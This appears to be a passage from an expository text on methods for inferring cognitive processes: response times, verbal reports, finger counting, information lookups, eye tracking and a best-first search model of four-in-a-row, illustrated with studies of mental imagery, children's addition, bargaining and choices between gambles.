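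In the 1984 version, 45 students waited up to 10 seconds between seeing the dots and seeing the arrow. From 1.5 to 12 centimeters, each additional centimeter between the arrow and the dot added 19.4 milliseconds to the response time. But when the tip of the arrow was exactly where the dot had been, people were unusually slow and missed the dot 37% of the time. Pinker and colleagues attributed this to imprecise memory. A small error in the dot's remembered position hardly changes its direction from the arrow when the dot is far away, but can make the arrow seem to miss when the dot is very close.

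Another 48 students heard a full description of the experiment and estimated its results. Their estimated times rose almost linearly with distance (correlation 0.98), but the students did not foresee the slow responses at zero distance. They also expected more errors for distant dots, whereas the real errors were most common for the nearest dots and roughly constant from 3 centimeters on. Even the match on times is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenter had told the students the highest and lowest times from the real experiment. They only had to guess that distant dots take longer and space their answers evenly.

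Pinker and colleagues took the mismatches as evidence that people in the real experiment were not acting out their expectations. Pylyshyn answered a similar argument from Finke and Pinker's earlier work. He argued that the researchers had not anticipated the slow responses at the shortest distance either, and that these probably came from a different mechanism, such as crowding. The straight part of the line could therefore still reflect tacit knowledge. This is a fair point, but to delay a response in proportion to distance, people would first have to find out how far away the dot was, and the task gave them no reason to do so.

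Another worry was that people were running their eyes or attention over the visible field, so Pinker and colleagues had sixteen students memorize three dots and close their eyes. The students heard each arrow's direction as an hour on a clock face and its position as a pair of coordinates. Responses took 5 seconds or more, and times increased less consistently with distance. They rose across the three longer distances, but the shortest distance took longer than the two in the middle.

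Experimenters' expectations are another possible source of the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments* describes a 1983 study by Margaret Intons-Peterson, who had assistants run scanning and rotation tasks with both imagined and visible material. She led half the assistants to expect better performance with imagined material and the other half to expect it with visible material. All the assistants read the same script, but participants did better in the condition where their assistant expected them to. Videotapes showed that the assistants had read the instructions for that condition more slowly and clearly.

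This is a serious warning about comparisons between imagery and perception. It is weaker evidence against a straight-line relation between time and distance, since the assistants had no false expectations about distance. Jolicoeur and Kosslyn pointed out that times in her scanning task still rose with distance, whatever the assistants expected (*Is time to scan visual images due to demand characteristics?*, 1985).

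Later evidence has not settled the matter. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that people's speed at scanning images correlated highly with their speed at scanning visible displays. This would be expected if both use the same machinery, but people who know how fast they look at things could perhaps reproduce that speed. *Mental Imagery – Eyes Open and Shut* (2020) attributes the faster scanning found with open eyes to attention moving across the visible scene, so some experiments on images have partly measured looking.

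Kosslyn's side can still claim that people do something that takes longer over greater distances, even when nobody tells them to scan. Pylyshyn's side can claim that these times do not show that images are like pictures, and that people told to imagine a journey may be reproducing its duration. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation and that evidence from the brain is needed. Pylyshyn thought that the brain evidence did not favor the view that images are like pictures either. He also admitted that he did not believe imagery works just like other reasoning, and said his claim was only that nobody had yet specified the difference.

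### How an estimate might be made

The 48 students who estimated times never judged an arrow in the experiment, but over most of the range their estimates rose with distance, as the real times did. A person can therefore match how the timing of a process varies without going through the process. If a student writes down 1,100 milliseconds for a dot 6 centimeters away, the student is predicting how long the judgment would take, and the number doesn't measure the student's own processing.

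But the students may still have simulated something. One might have briefly imagined a near dot and a distant dot and filled in the values between them, while another applied the rule that greater distances take longer. Both would have written down a straight line. Timing the estimates could help tell these students apart, because someone who mentally runs through every case should take longer to make an estimate for a distant dot.

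It is also informative that the students who worked only from a description did not predict the delay for very near dots. Pinker noticed the trouble with these dots when he tried the closed-eyes task himself. A little uncertainty about a dot's position left him unsure whether to answer yes or no, and he had to picture the arrow or the dot again.

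## Children's addition: averaged times and reported steps

Young children often count aloud or on their fingers when they add, and they can say afterwards how they got the answer. Psychologists can therefore check conclusions drawn from response times against what the children did and said. In the best-known case, the average times fitted one method very well, but the children reported using it on only about a third of the problems.

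### Counting up from the larger number

In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman proposed that first graders add two numbers by starting at the larger one and counting up. For 6 + 3, a child starts at 6 and counts "7, 8, 9". For 6 + 2, the child stops at 8. If every count takes the same time, then

response time = a + b × min(m, n)

where min(m, n) is the smaller of the two numbers, b is the time for one count, and a covers everything else, such as reading the problem and pressing a button. Psychologists call this the min model.

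Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, had already tested it on 37 first graders in California. Once a day for five days, the children worked through all 55 problems that add two one-digit numbers to get 9 or less. Groen treated the first day as practice and averaged each child's times for correct answers on the other four days. He left out responses of 10 seconds or more because bored children sometimes turned around to look at the experimenter before answering.

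Groen compared the min model with four other ways of counting: counting out both numbers from zero, or starting at the left-hand, right-hand or smaller number and counting on from there. A child needs one more count for 6 + 3 than for 6 + 2 whether counting from zero or from the larger number, so comparing these problems can't distinguish those two methods. Comparing 6 + 3 with 7 + 2 is better because both take nine counts from zero, but counting up from the larger number takes three counts for the first and two for the second.

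The min model gave the best fit for 20 children, and counting from zero for one. None of the five methods fit the other 16 acceptably. When Groen pooled the times of the 20 children, they had answered "ties" such as 3 + 3 faster than the model predicted, and he supposed that they had memorized these sums. With that adjustment, a was 2.51 seconds and b was 0.41 seconds, which gives 3.74 seconds for 6 + 3 and 3.33 seconds for 6 + 2. The model then accounted for 76% of the variation in average times between problems. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) gives the same slope for the 1972 study, 410 milliseconds per count.

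This is a good fit for a formula with two adjustable quantities, especially since the children's teachers had not taught them to count up from the larger number. But the 76% comes only from children whose own times already favored the model. Before the adjustment for ties, the model accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in each of these children's times.

Suppes and Groen (1967) also gave two warnings in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, which reports an earlier experiment with 30 children. A search through a memorized table of sums could be set up to predict exactly the same times as the min model, which is the kind of mimicry found in memory search. Different children might also use different methods.

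### One average, several methods

Robert Siegler found that the same child uses different methods to add. In a 1987 paper on the perils of averaging data over strategies, he analyzed children's times together with what they said they had done on each problem. He summarizes the results in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*. Averaged over all trials, the times rose in a straight line with the smaller number being added, as in earlier studies. But the children reported five methods in all, and most reported at least three. They said they had counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. Other common methods were counting from one and remembering the answer.

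Groen had analyzed each child separately to avoid mixing different children together. That doesn't help if each child's average is itself a mixture.

To see how the average can mislead, suppose children solve four sums that all come to 10 and need 2 seconds for everything except counting. On 40% of trials they count up from the larger number, taking 1 second per count. On the other 60% they remember the answer, which takes no extra time.

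| Problem | Counted up (40% of trials) | Remembered (60% of trials) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 3 seconds | 2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 8 + 2 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 7 + 3 | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 + 4 | 6 seconds | 2 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

The averages fit the min model perfectly, with 0.4 seconds per count. The children actually remember most of the answers and take a full second per count when they do count up, but a researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that they always count up, at 0.4 seconds per count. A program trained to predict the averages could do so from the smaller addend alone, without representing the children's use of memory.

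The averages could be the same even if nobody counted up from the larger number. Suppose that children who don't remember an answer count from one to ten at 0.4 seconds per count, and so take 6 seconds on each of the four problems. If they do this on 10% of trials for 9 + 1, 20% for 8 + 2, 30% for 7 + 3 and 40% for 6 + 4, the averages are again 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 seconds. The averages rise only because children remember the answer less often. These percentages are invented, but Siegler found that children's choice of method depends on the problem, with counting from one more common on 5 + 5 than on 9 + 1.

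In both examples, separating the trials by method shows what happened. Siegler did this with the real data, using the children's reports. When children said they had counted up from the larger number, the min model accounted for 86% of the variation in times, more than in the averaged data. When they reported any other method, it always accounted for less than 40%.

This is also evidence that the reports were mostly accurate. If they had been unrelated to what the children did, each group of trials would have contained a similar mixture of methods, and the model would have fitted all the groups about equally well. If children had said "I counted" simply because an answer had taken a long time, the slow trials would have been grouped together, but that would not by itself explain why times within the group followed the smaller number so closely.

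Groen and Parkman had themselves proposed a mixture for adults, whose times rose by only 20 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number. This seemed far too fast for counting, so they suggested that adults nearly always remember the answer but count on about 5% of trials. At 400 milliseconds per count, that would raise the average by 20 milliseconds for each unit. By the same reasoning, the children's slope of 410 milliseconds might also have come from slower counting on some trials and none on others.

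Later data make this more plausible. Behrens, Kühn and Jäkel (2024), in *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis*, used an experiment in which 200 seventh graders explained each answer right after giving it. The students got 1,786 of their 6,855 correct answers by counting up from the larger number, and on those trials they took an estimated average of 0.43 seconds per count. It would be surprising if first graders counted slightly faster than twelve-year-olds, but twelve-year-olds who still count may be unusually slow at arithmetic, so the comparison is only suggestive.

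### Steps that an observer can see

Finger counting can show how a child is adding before the child gives an answer. For 3 + 2, one child raises three fingers on one hand and two on the other, then counts all five. Another raises one finger at a time while counting straight from 1 to 5. A third starts from 3 and raises only two fingers, for "4, 5". All three answer 5, but an observer can tell the methods apart by watching the fingers, much as one can tell the scanning program from the halving program by looking at which names each has left to check.

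Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, filmed 207 Swiss children doing sums every six months from age four and a half to seven and a half. A second person independently coded a sample of the recordings and agreed with the original coding of finger methods 95% of the time. At age six, 43 of the 112 children who used their fingers used two or three finger methods in the same session. This confirms, without relying on the children's own reports, that one child can use several methods within a few minutes.

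But observers can learn less from children's fingers as the children get better at adding. By seven and a half, even the children who still used their fingers solved 80% of the problems without visible finger counting. Krenger and colleagues call these solutions mental, a category that could include both silent counting and remembering. They also could not classify some finger movements, because children hid their hands or barely moved their fingers.

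Written partial results have a similar use. Some second and third graders solve 43 + 26 as 40 + 20 + 6 + 3, and others as 46 + 20 + 3. If a child writes down each running total, the first method gives 60, 66 and 69, and the second starts from 46 and gives 66 and 69. A 66 in the margin fits both methods, but a 60 would point to the first and a 46 to the second. A partial result helps identify the child's method only if at least one of the competing methods would not produce it.

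A child's written answer can also suggest a step the child never took. Groen describes an experiment in which fourth graders filled in blanks in equations such as 2 × 3 = 3 × _. They had learned that numbers can be multiplied in any order, so a correct 2 looks like an application of that rule. But their errors suggested that most of them just looked for a number on the left that was missing on the right. The written reasoning of language models raises the same difficulty.

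Errors can reveal unwritten partial results. According to Siegler, a child who works out 8 × 4 by adding fours may add one too few and get 28, or one too many and get 36. A slip in the addition might give 33. However, children make the same kinds of errors when they answer from memory, probably because they associate the problem with their earlier wrong answers. An answer of 28 therefore suggests that the child has added fours at some point, but not necessarily on this occasion.

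Researchers can learn more by changing the problem and watching whether the steps change. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds seven sums a day for about 30 sessions, filming them and asking how they had solved each one. None of the nine children had shown signs of knowing how to count up from the larger number, and seven discovered it during the experiment. Siegler and Jenkins then introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which takes 27 counts from one but only three from the larger number. Within two sessions, children's use of counting up rose from 15% to 65% of the trials that involved counting. They kept using the method when the problems became easier again. The shift would be expected if the number of counts matters to the children, and hard to explain if their reported methods had nothing to do with how they added.

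### What people can report

Groen considered asking his first graders to think aloud but decided against it. He worried that talking might change how they added, that further questions might prompt them to use a different method, and that young children might say nothing useful or something misleading. An experimenter's reactions could also influence what people say. In a 1962 experiment that Groen cites, William Verplanck used approval to shape people's actions and their explanations of those actions almost independently.

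Newell and Simon relied heavily on spoken records in their work on puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD, mainly because a response time gives one number for a whole problem, whereas a person who thinks aloud may mention a new partial result every few seconds. If someone said "so R must be odd", Newell and Simon treated the remark as evidence that the person had this information at that point. They could do this without accepting the person's own theory of how the mind works.

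In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Simon developed this into a general defense of verbal reports. They argued that people can report information passing through their attention, and that saying it aloud may slow them down but usually doesn't change the order of their steps. Asking people to explain or justify each step is riskier because it makes them do thinking the task doesn't require. For short tasks, a report given immediately afterwards can also be accurate, because the steps are still in memory. Asking people how they usually solve such problems invites them to fill in gaps with guesses.

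The best-known case against verbal reports is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior much as an outsider would, with a plausible theory and without observing the process behind the behavior.

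These positions can be reconciled. The shoppers were explaining why they had made a choice, and the position of the stockings could have influenced them without their ever thinking about it. The children were describing how they had found an answer, and someone who counts "7, 8, 9" has to attend to each number along the way. Ericsson and Simon's account therefore predicts much better reports from the children than from the shoppers.

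The children's reports were still sometimes wrong. In Siegler and Jenkins's experiment, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Researchers therefore often prioritize what they can see or hear. In *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children's addition strategy use* (2023), if a child counted on their fingers but said they just knew the answer, the experimenters recorded finger counting. Two judges who classified children's reports in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* (2018) agreed on 97% of problems, which shows that the reports were clear, but they could still have been false.

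Response times can check the reports independently, as they did for Siegler, but only if researchers haven't already used them to classify those reports. *Effect of Finger Gnosis on Young Chinese Children's Addition Skills* (2020) counted a child who said they "just knew" an answer as having remembered it only if the response was also relatively fast. This rule probably prevents some mistakes, but it also means that the speed of the "remembered" answers can't show that the children were right about remembering them.

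Reports of remembering an answer are hardest to check in adults, because adults show no visible steps to compare the reports with. Barrouillet and Thevenot timed 91 students on sums of numbers from 1 to 4, which most psychologists believe adults answer from memory. Average times still rose with the size of the numbers, from 676 milliseconds for 1 + 2 to 731 for 1 + 4 and 752 for 3 + 4. In an earlier experiment by Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues, times also rose somewhat with larger numbers on trials where adults said they had remembered the answer.

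One explanation is that people remember larger sums less well because they practiced them less and made more mistakes on them as children. Barrouillet and Thevenot suspect instead that adults move very quickly along a mental number line or the sequence of number words. Asking people which they do is unlikely to help, because at the 20 milliseconds per step found in 1972, counting up three would take 60 milliseconds and would probably feel just like remembering.

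## Bargaining and gambling: what people look at before they choose

Someone dividing five dollars with a stranger or choosing between two gambles shows no intermediate steps, unlike a child counting on their fingers. But these choices depend on numbers, and an experimenter can control how people see them. If each number on a screen is hidden in a box that opens only while the mouse pointer is on it, the computer can record which numbers a person looked at, in what order and for how long. Researchers call these records lookups. An eye tracker, which follows a person's gaze with a camera, gives similar records while all the numbers stay in view.

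Lookups can distinguish between models because different ways of choosing require different numbers. Crawford (2006), in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, names two assumptions behind this. "Occurrence" means that if a person's decision rule depends on a hidden number, they must have looked at it at least once. "Adjacency" means that when people compare or combine two numbers, they look at one right after the other. Occurrence is hard to deny, but adjacency is less certain because people could open the boxes in any order, memorize the contents and do all their thinking afterwards.

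### Dividing a shrinking sum

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, used boxes to study bargaining. Two anonymous players had three rounds to agree on how to divide a sum of money. The first player proposed a division. If the second player refused, the sum shrank by about half and the second player made a proposal. If the first player refused, the sum shrank by half again and the first player made a final proposal. If the second player refused that, both got nothing.

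The sums were about $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25, but they varied slightly from game to game, so players had to open the boxes to know the exact amounts. They could open them as often as they liked, but couldn't write anything down. They had a new partner in every game.

Suppose both players want only to earn as much as possible, and each knows this about the other. The best opening offer then follows from backward induction, which means working out the last round first:

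1. In round 3, the first player can keep practically all of the $1.25, because the second player gets nothing by refusing.
2. In round 2, the second player therefore has to leave the first player $1.25 of the $2.50, and keeps the other $1.25.
3. In round 1, the first player therefore has to offer $1.25 of the $5.00, and keeps $3.75.

*Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993), which covers an earlier experiment with this game, gives the same solution. The best offer is the second sum minus the third, so with sums of $2.60 and $1.20 in the last two rounds, it would be $1.40. The first sum makes no difference as long as it is large enough. A player who reasons this way should open the third box early, move between the third and the second, and only then turn to the first.

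The players offered much more than $1.25. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998), an earlier version of the paper, reports an average of $2.11. Some players may have wanted to be fair, or feared that an insulted partner would refuse. Others may not have thought far ahead. We can't tell which explanation is right from the offers alone. A fair-minded player who halves the first sum offers $2.50. So does a selfish player who looks only one round ahead, because this player expects the partner to keep nearly all of the $2.50 in round 2. But the selfish player has to look in the second box as well as the first, while the fair-minded player needs only the first.

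According to Crawford, 10% of the players never opened the third box and 19% never opened the second. Players spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first sum, 20–30% on the second and 5–10% on the third, and they mostly moved forward from earlier rounds to later ones. The players who skipped a box cannot have worked out the solution, even if they offered $1.25, because they had not seen all the numbers needed. They might have guessed the amount if they knew that the sums roughly halved each time, but a guess would not give the exact offer. Players who looked at the later sums more often tended to make offers closer to $1.25, although the relationship was weak.

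The researchers then told players that their partner was a computer program that would play rationally and selfishly. Nobody needs to be fair to a program, and a program won't refuse money out of spite, yet the average offer fell only to $1.84 and the lookups hardly changed. After four games, the researchers taught the same players backward induction, without telling them which boxes to open. The average offer fell to $1.22, and the lookups came close to the backward pattern.

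This is the experiment's best evidence that lookups can track reasoning. The experimenters changed how people thought about the game, and both the offers and the lookups changed as backward induction predicts. The result also makes the memorizing objection less plausible here, since trained players could have memorized the sums in any order but mostly didn't. However, a lesson that starts with the last round may itself encourage people to open the last box first.

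It is harder to say how much of the original generosity came from failing to think ahead. Playing against a program removed 27 of the 86 cents by which the average offer exceeded $1.25, and training removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues attributed most of the excess to limited computation and some to fairness. Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, reads the same experiment as showing that the two contributed about equally. The 27 cents can't settle the question, because playing against a rational program removes doubt about how the partner will think as well as concern for fairness. That doubt affects offers, since a player who can solve the game still has to deal with a partner who can't. When trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

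Researchers can also detect short-sighted play from choices alone if they have enough of them. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) examines more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants take turns spinning a wheel and decide whether to spin again. Many contestants seemed to consider only how to beat the next contestant, not the one after.

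In other games, lookups can distinguish rules that lead to the same choices. Miguel Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Bruno Broseta had people play 18 games in which two players each choose an option and the combination determines what both earn. Choosing the option with the highest average payoff and choosing the one with the highest single payoff led to the same choices in these games. When the researchers also took lookups into account, their estimates shifted toward the averaging rule, but this was partly because the other rule allowed so many patterns of looking that it predicted very little about where people would look.

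### Choosing a gamble without weighing it

Most theories of choice between gambles involve multiplying and adding. An 80% chance of winning 4,000 has an expected value of 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200, so by that measure it is better than a certain 3,000. Expected utility theory replaces the amounts with how much people value them. Cumulative prospect theory also adjusts the probabilities, typically giving small ones too much weight. Economists and psychologists often treat these theories as "as-if" models, meaning that people choose as if they did the multiplication, whether or not they actually do.

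Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a process instead in 2006. For two gambles that can't lose money and have two possible outcomes each, the steps are:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
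3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

In the choice above, the largest gain is 4,000. A tenth of that is 400, which the heuristic rounds to 500 because people tend to think in round numbers such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on. The minimum gain is 0 for the gamble and 3,000 for the sure thing. That difference is more than 500, so the heuristic stops at the first step and predicts that people will choose the sure 3,000. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people did.

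Now suppose the choice is between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. Both minimum gains are 0, and their probabilities, 80% and 75%, differ by only 5 points, so the third step decides. The heuristic predicts that people will choose the 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% did. Expected utility theory cannot explain both majorities with one set of values, because preferring the sure 3,000 means valuing it at more than 0.8 times as much as 4,000, while preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 means valuing 3,000 at less than 0.8 times as much.

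Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 choices from four earlier sets of experiments. It predicted the majority's choice in 87% of them, compared with 77% for cumulative prospect theory, whose five adjustable quantities they had estimated from other sets of choices. This is impressive for a rule with nothing to adjust. But the people in a majority may choose in different ways, just as the children's average addition times came from a mixture of methods.

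The heuristic also fails badly when one gamble is much better than the other. Given a 74% chance of 88 or an 86% chance of 19, it picks the second, because the probabilities of getting nothing, 26% and 14%, differ by more than 10 points. Most people preferred the first. Brandstätter and colleagues reply that the heuristic is meant for difficult choices, and suggest that people look for a decisive advantage before they use it. In another set of 450 choices, the heuristic did better than the weighing theories when expected values were similar and worse when one was more than about twice the other.

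### Did people follow the steps?

The heuristic describes the steps people take to reach a choice, so it predicts response times as well as choices. People should take longer when they need all three steps than when the first is enough. Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students on 40 choices each. For gambles with two outcomes, the median time was 9.3 seconds when one step was enough and 10.1 seconds when the heuristic needed three. With five outcomes, the median rose from 10.3 to 11.8 seconds. The effect was weaker for losses and for gambles with dissimilar expected values, and in both cases could have been due to chance.

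These times are in the predicted direction, but other processes could produce them too. A choice reaches the third step only when the gambles are close on the first two comparisons. In a drift diffusion model, where the person weighs everything, close gambles can also take longer.

The order in which people look up amounts and probabilities can be more specific evidence of how they choose. Someone who multiplies 4,000 by 80% should tend to look from an amount to its own probability. Someone following the priority heuristic should look from one gamble's minimum gain to the other's, then between the two probabilities if necessary. In *Process models deserve process data*, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008) found many more moves between an amount and its probability than the heuristic implies. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch (2008) used gambles for which the heuristic and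 cumulative prospect theory predicted different choices, and found that prospect theory predicted people's choices better.

In a study published in 2011, Glöckner and Ann-Katrin Herbold tracked people's eye movements during 40 choices between gambles. The choices, response times and eye movements all conflicted with the heuristic. Cumulative prospect theory predicted the choices well, but the response times and eye movements did not suggest that people were deliberately calculating weighted sums. Glöckner and Herbold thought it more likely that people combine the information partly automatically. So the theory predicted choices better than the heuristic did, but it was no better supported as a literal account of the steps people took.

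The heuristic's defenders can reasonably reply that people have to read the gambles to find the minimum gains before they can compare them. Brandstätter and colleagues assume that people first look at everything once, whatever strategy they then use. If so, lookups that move between an amount and its probability may be ordinary reading, since the two appear side by side. In their 2008 reply to critics, Brandstätter and colleagues agreed that process models need process tests, and they derived numerical predictions and tested them. They also argued that every strategy predicts some choices well and others badly.

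The reading stage makes the heuristic much harder to test. In the bargaining game, a box that stayed closed ruled out any line of reasoning that depended on its contents. With gambles, people may look at every number and still ignore most of them when they choose. Even a choice that ends at the first step requires the maximum gain, because the threshold for a big enough difference depends on it. The heuristic's defenders have to specify when reading ends and choosing begins for the lookups to remain informative.

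An intervention test avoids that problem. If the chance of winning 4,000 rises from 80% to 99%, the heuristic still predicts that people will take the sure 3,000, because the minimum gains haven't changed and the comparison stops there. Anyone whose choice changes must have used the probability. *How to study cognitive decision algorithms* (2010) reports experiments that varied the minimum gains, their probabilities and the maximum gains separately. The probabilities influenced choices even when the minimum gains were far enough apart to stop the search, and they had more influence then than when the minimum gains were close.

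This is stronger evidence against the heuristic than the lookups, because it shows which numbers affected the choice. Some people may still use the heuristic for some gambles, but it seems unlikely that most people choose this way, even though the heuristic matches so many majority decisions.

### The objection from economics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, reject this kind of test for economic theories. They argue that economic theory is meant to explain choices, so only choices can test it. If people choose as if they maximized expected utility, the theory holds even if they never calculate it. Their main target was brain data, but the argument extends to eye movements and lookups.

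They are right about outcome-level models, which eye tracking can't refute because these models only predict choices and don't describe how people make them. But the objection doesn't protect the priority heuristic, which was proposed as a description of what people do. Even people who only want to predict choices may have reasons to care about the process.

Crawford's reason is that knowing the process helps predict choices in new situations. Suppose one bargainer uses backward induction and another always offers a quarter of the first sum. With sums of $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25, both offer $1.25. If the sums become $5.00, $4.00 and $1.00, the first bargainer offers $3.00, while the second still offers $1.25. Gul and Pesendorfer could point out that choices in the new game would reveal the difference. But lookups may reveal it before anyone plays the new game, because the second bargainer has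 no reason to open the later boxes. Crawford accepts that a good enough experiment could in principle separate the models by choices alone, but says this is often barely feasible in interesting games.

Crawford also notes that opening a box is a voluntary act, unlike activity in a brain region. Economists can therefore analyze lookups as choices with their own benefits and drawbacks.

In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer argues that economists have too many theories that fit the same choices. For example, about a dozen theories explain why people avoid bets whose odds they don't know. Process data, such as where people look and how much their pupils widen, can help choose between such theories. In one experiment, people who knew a secret number sent messages about it to others who would benefit from the truth. The senders were more honest than purely selfish people should have been.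 If they felt guilty about lying, they should have looked at what the other person stood to earn, and their pupils should have widened when they lied. If they just found it difficult to work out how much to lie, their pupils should also have widened, but they should have paid little attention to the other person's earnings. The researchers tentatively favored the second explanation.

Gul and Pesendorfer also argue that the usual language of economics can accommodate mistakes. Americans in London often look the wrong way before crossing the street, and Gul and Pesendorfer say that crossing only when no car is coming may be a strategy unavailable to these tourists. Camerer answers that the tourists can look right but look left out of habit. People get better at overriding such habits with practice and worse at it when distracted. An economist who treats the mistake as a habit can therefore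 predict that tourists will make it more often while talking on their phones, which doesn't follow from calling the safe strategy unavailable.

Others have questioned which evidence Gul and Pesendorfer exclude from economics. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, object that Gul and Pesendorfer dismiss some facts about processing as irrelevant to economics but not others, without a good reason. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that ordinary economic theory already relies on evidence other than choices, because no choice could reveal some of its content.

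### Looking, using and choosing

Lookups are most convincing when they rule something out. A player who never opens a box can't have used the exact number inside. Opening a box doesn't prove that the player used the number, because people may open one out of curiosity or because it comes next on the screen. If the rounds are listed from top to bottom, someone who reads down the page will open them in forward order whatever they are thinking.

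The display can also change how people choose. In the bargaining experiment, people who had to open boxes made offers much like those in earlier experiments with visible sums. That is reassuring about the offers, but the same offers could have come from different reasoning. With gambles, even a small change in layout can reverse the choice. Michael Birnbaum asked people to choose between two urns of 100 marbles:

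- Urn A had 85 red marbles worth $100, 10 white worth $50 and 5 blue worth $50.
- Urn B had 85 black marbles worth $100, 10 yellow worth $100 and 5 purple worth $7.

Most people, 63%, chose B. Birnbaum then combined marbles with the same prize, so that A had 85 marbles worth $100 and 15 worth $50, and B had 95 worth $100 and 5 worth $7. The chances of each prize were the same as before, but now only 20% chose B. The priority heuristic predicts A both times, because $50 is a much better minimum than $7. A lookup study using one version might reveal little about how people handle the other.

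Later research on gaze raises the further possibility that looking influences the choice. In 2010, Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel tracked people's eyes while they chose between two snacks, and fitted a version of the drift diffusion model in which evidence depends on where the person is looking. While someone looks at the left snack, the evidence moves toward it at a rate proportional to

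value of left − θ × value of right

and the roles reverse when the gaze moves to the right snack. A θ below 1 means that the snack out of focus counts for less. The best fit was about 0.3. If both snacks have a value of 5, the evidence moves toward whichever one the person is looking at, at a rate of 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 3.5. Equal looking times cancel out. If the person looks left 60% of the time, the average rate is 0.6 × 3.5 − 0.4 × 3.5 = 0.7 in favor of the left snack, although the person likes both equally.

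People might also look longer at a snack because they already prefer it. To test this, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel had earlier controlled how long each item appeared on screen. People chose appealing foods somewhat more often when they had seen them for longer, and unpleasant foods less often. Looking time therefore had some effect of its own, and someone who predicts a choice from looking time may be relying on that effect without knowing why the person likes either snack.

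## Four-in-a-row: a planning model tested on times and eye movements

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fitted a model to people's moves in a game called four-in-a-row, then tested whether the model could also predict how long people thought and where they looked. In the bargaining experiment, players needed at most three numbers, and researchers could tell which ones they ignored because those boxes stayed closed. Board game players can see the whole position at once, but the future positions they consider exist only in their imagination, and there are usually far too many to go through.

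Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. Pieces can go on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where they drop to the bottom of a column. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions.

### How the model chooses a move

The model starts with a quick estimate of how good a position is. It measures how close each player's pieces are to the center and counts four patterns: two adjacent pieces with room to become four, two separated pieces on a line of four squares that is otherwise empty, three pieces with the fourth square empty, and four in a row. For Black, the estimate is

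value = w₀ × (Black's closeness to the center − White's) + Σ wᵢ × (Black's count of pattern i − White's) + noise

where each weight w sets how much a feature matters, and the random noise makes the model's choices vary, as people's do. The model also multiplies the pattern counts of whoever moves next by a constant. Three in a row wins immediately if it is your turn, but if it isn't, your opponent can block it.

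The model then searches ahead as follows:

1. Occasionally, make a random move and skip everything else. Otherwise, overlook each pattern on the board with a fixed probability, and ignore the overlooked ones for the rest of the turn.
2. Find the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and estimate the value of every legal move at the end of it.
3. Discard any of these moves that are worse than the best one by more than a set threshold.
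4. Update the values of the earlier moves in the line, assuming that each player will pick whatever is best for them.
5. Stop with a fixed probability, or if the result of the game is now certain. Otherwise go back to step 2.
6. Play the move with the highest value.

Suppose Black has two candidate moves, valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The model searches the first move and finds a reply for White that would lower its value to 0.3. White would presumably play that reply, so the first move is now worth 0.3, and the model searches the second next. Computer scientists call this best-first search because it always extends the line that looks best so far.

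Discarding weak moves saves work but can cause blunders. If the model fails to detect a row that needs one more piece to make four, it may discard the winning move before checking whether it wins. People also sometimes miss an immediate win.

### Reading depth from moves

The model has ten adjustable quantities: five weights, the constant for the player to move, the threshold for discarding moves, and the probabilities of stopping, overlooking a pattern and moving at random. The researchers estimated them separately for each player, using only the player's moves. They had no formula for the probability of a given move, so they ran the model repeatedly on each position and compared its moves with the player's.

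In the first experiment, 40 people played each other in pairs without a time limit, making about 137 moves each. The researchers fitted the model to four fifths of each player's moves and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The model predicted 40.8% of moves correctly, compared with 4% for a random guess among 25 empty squares. Versions without search, without the patterns or without overlooking predicted less accurately.

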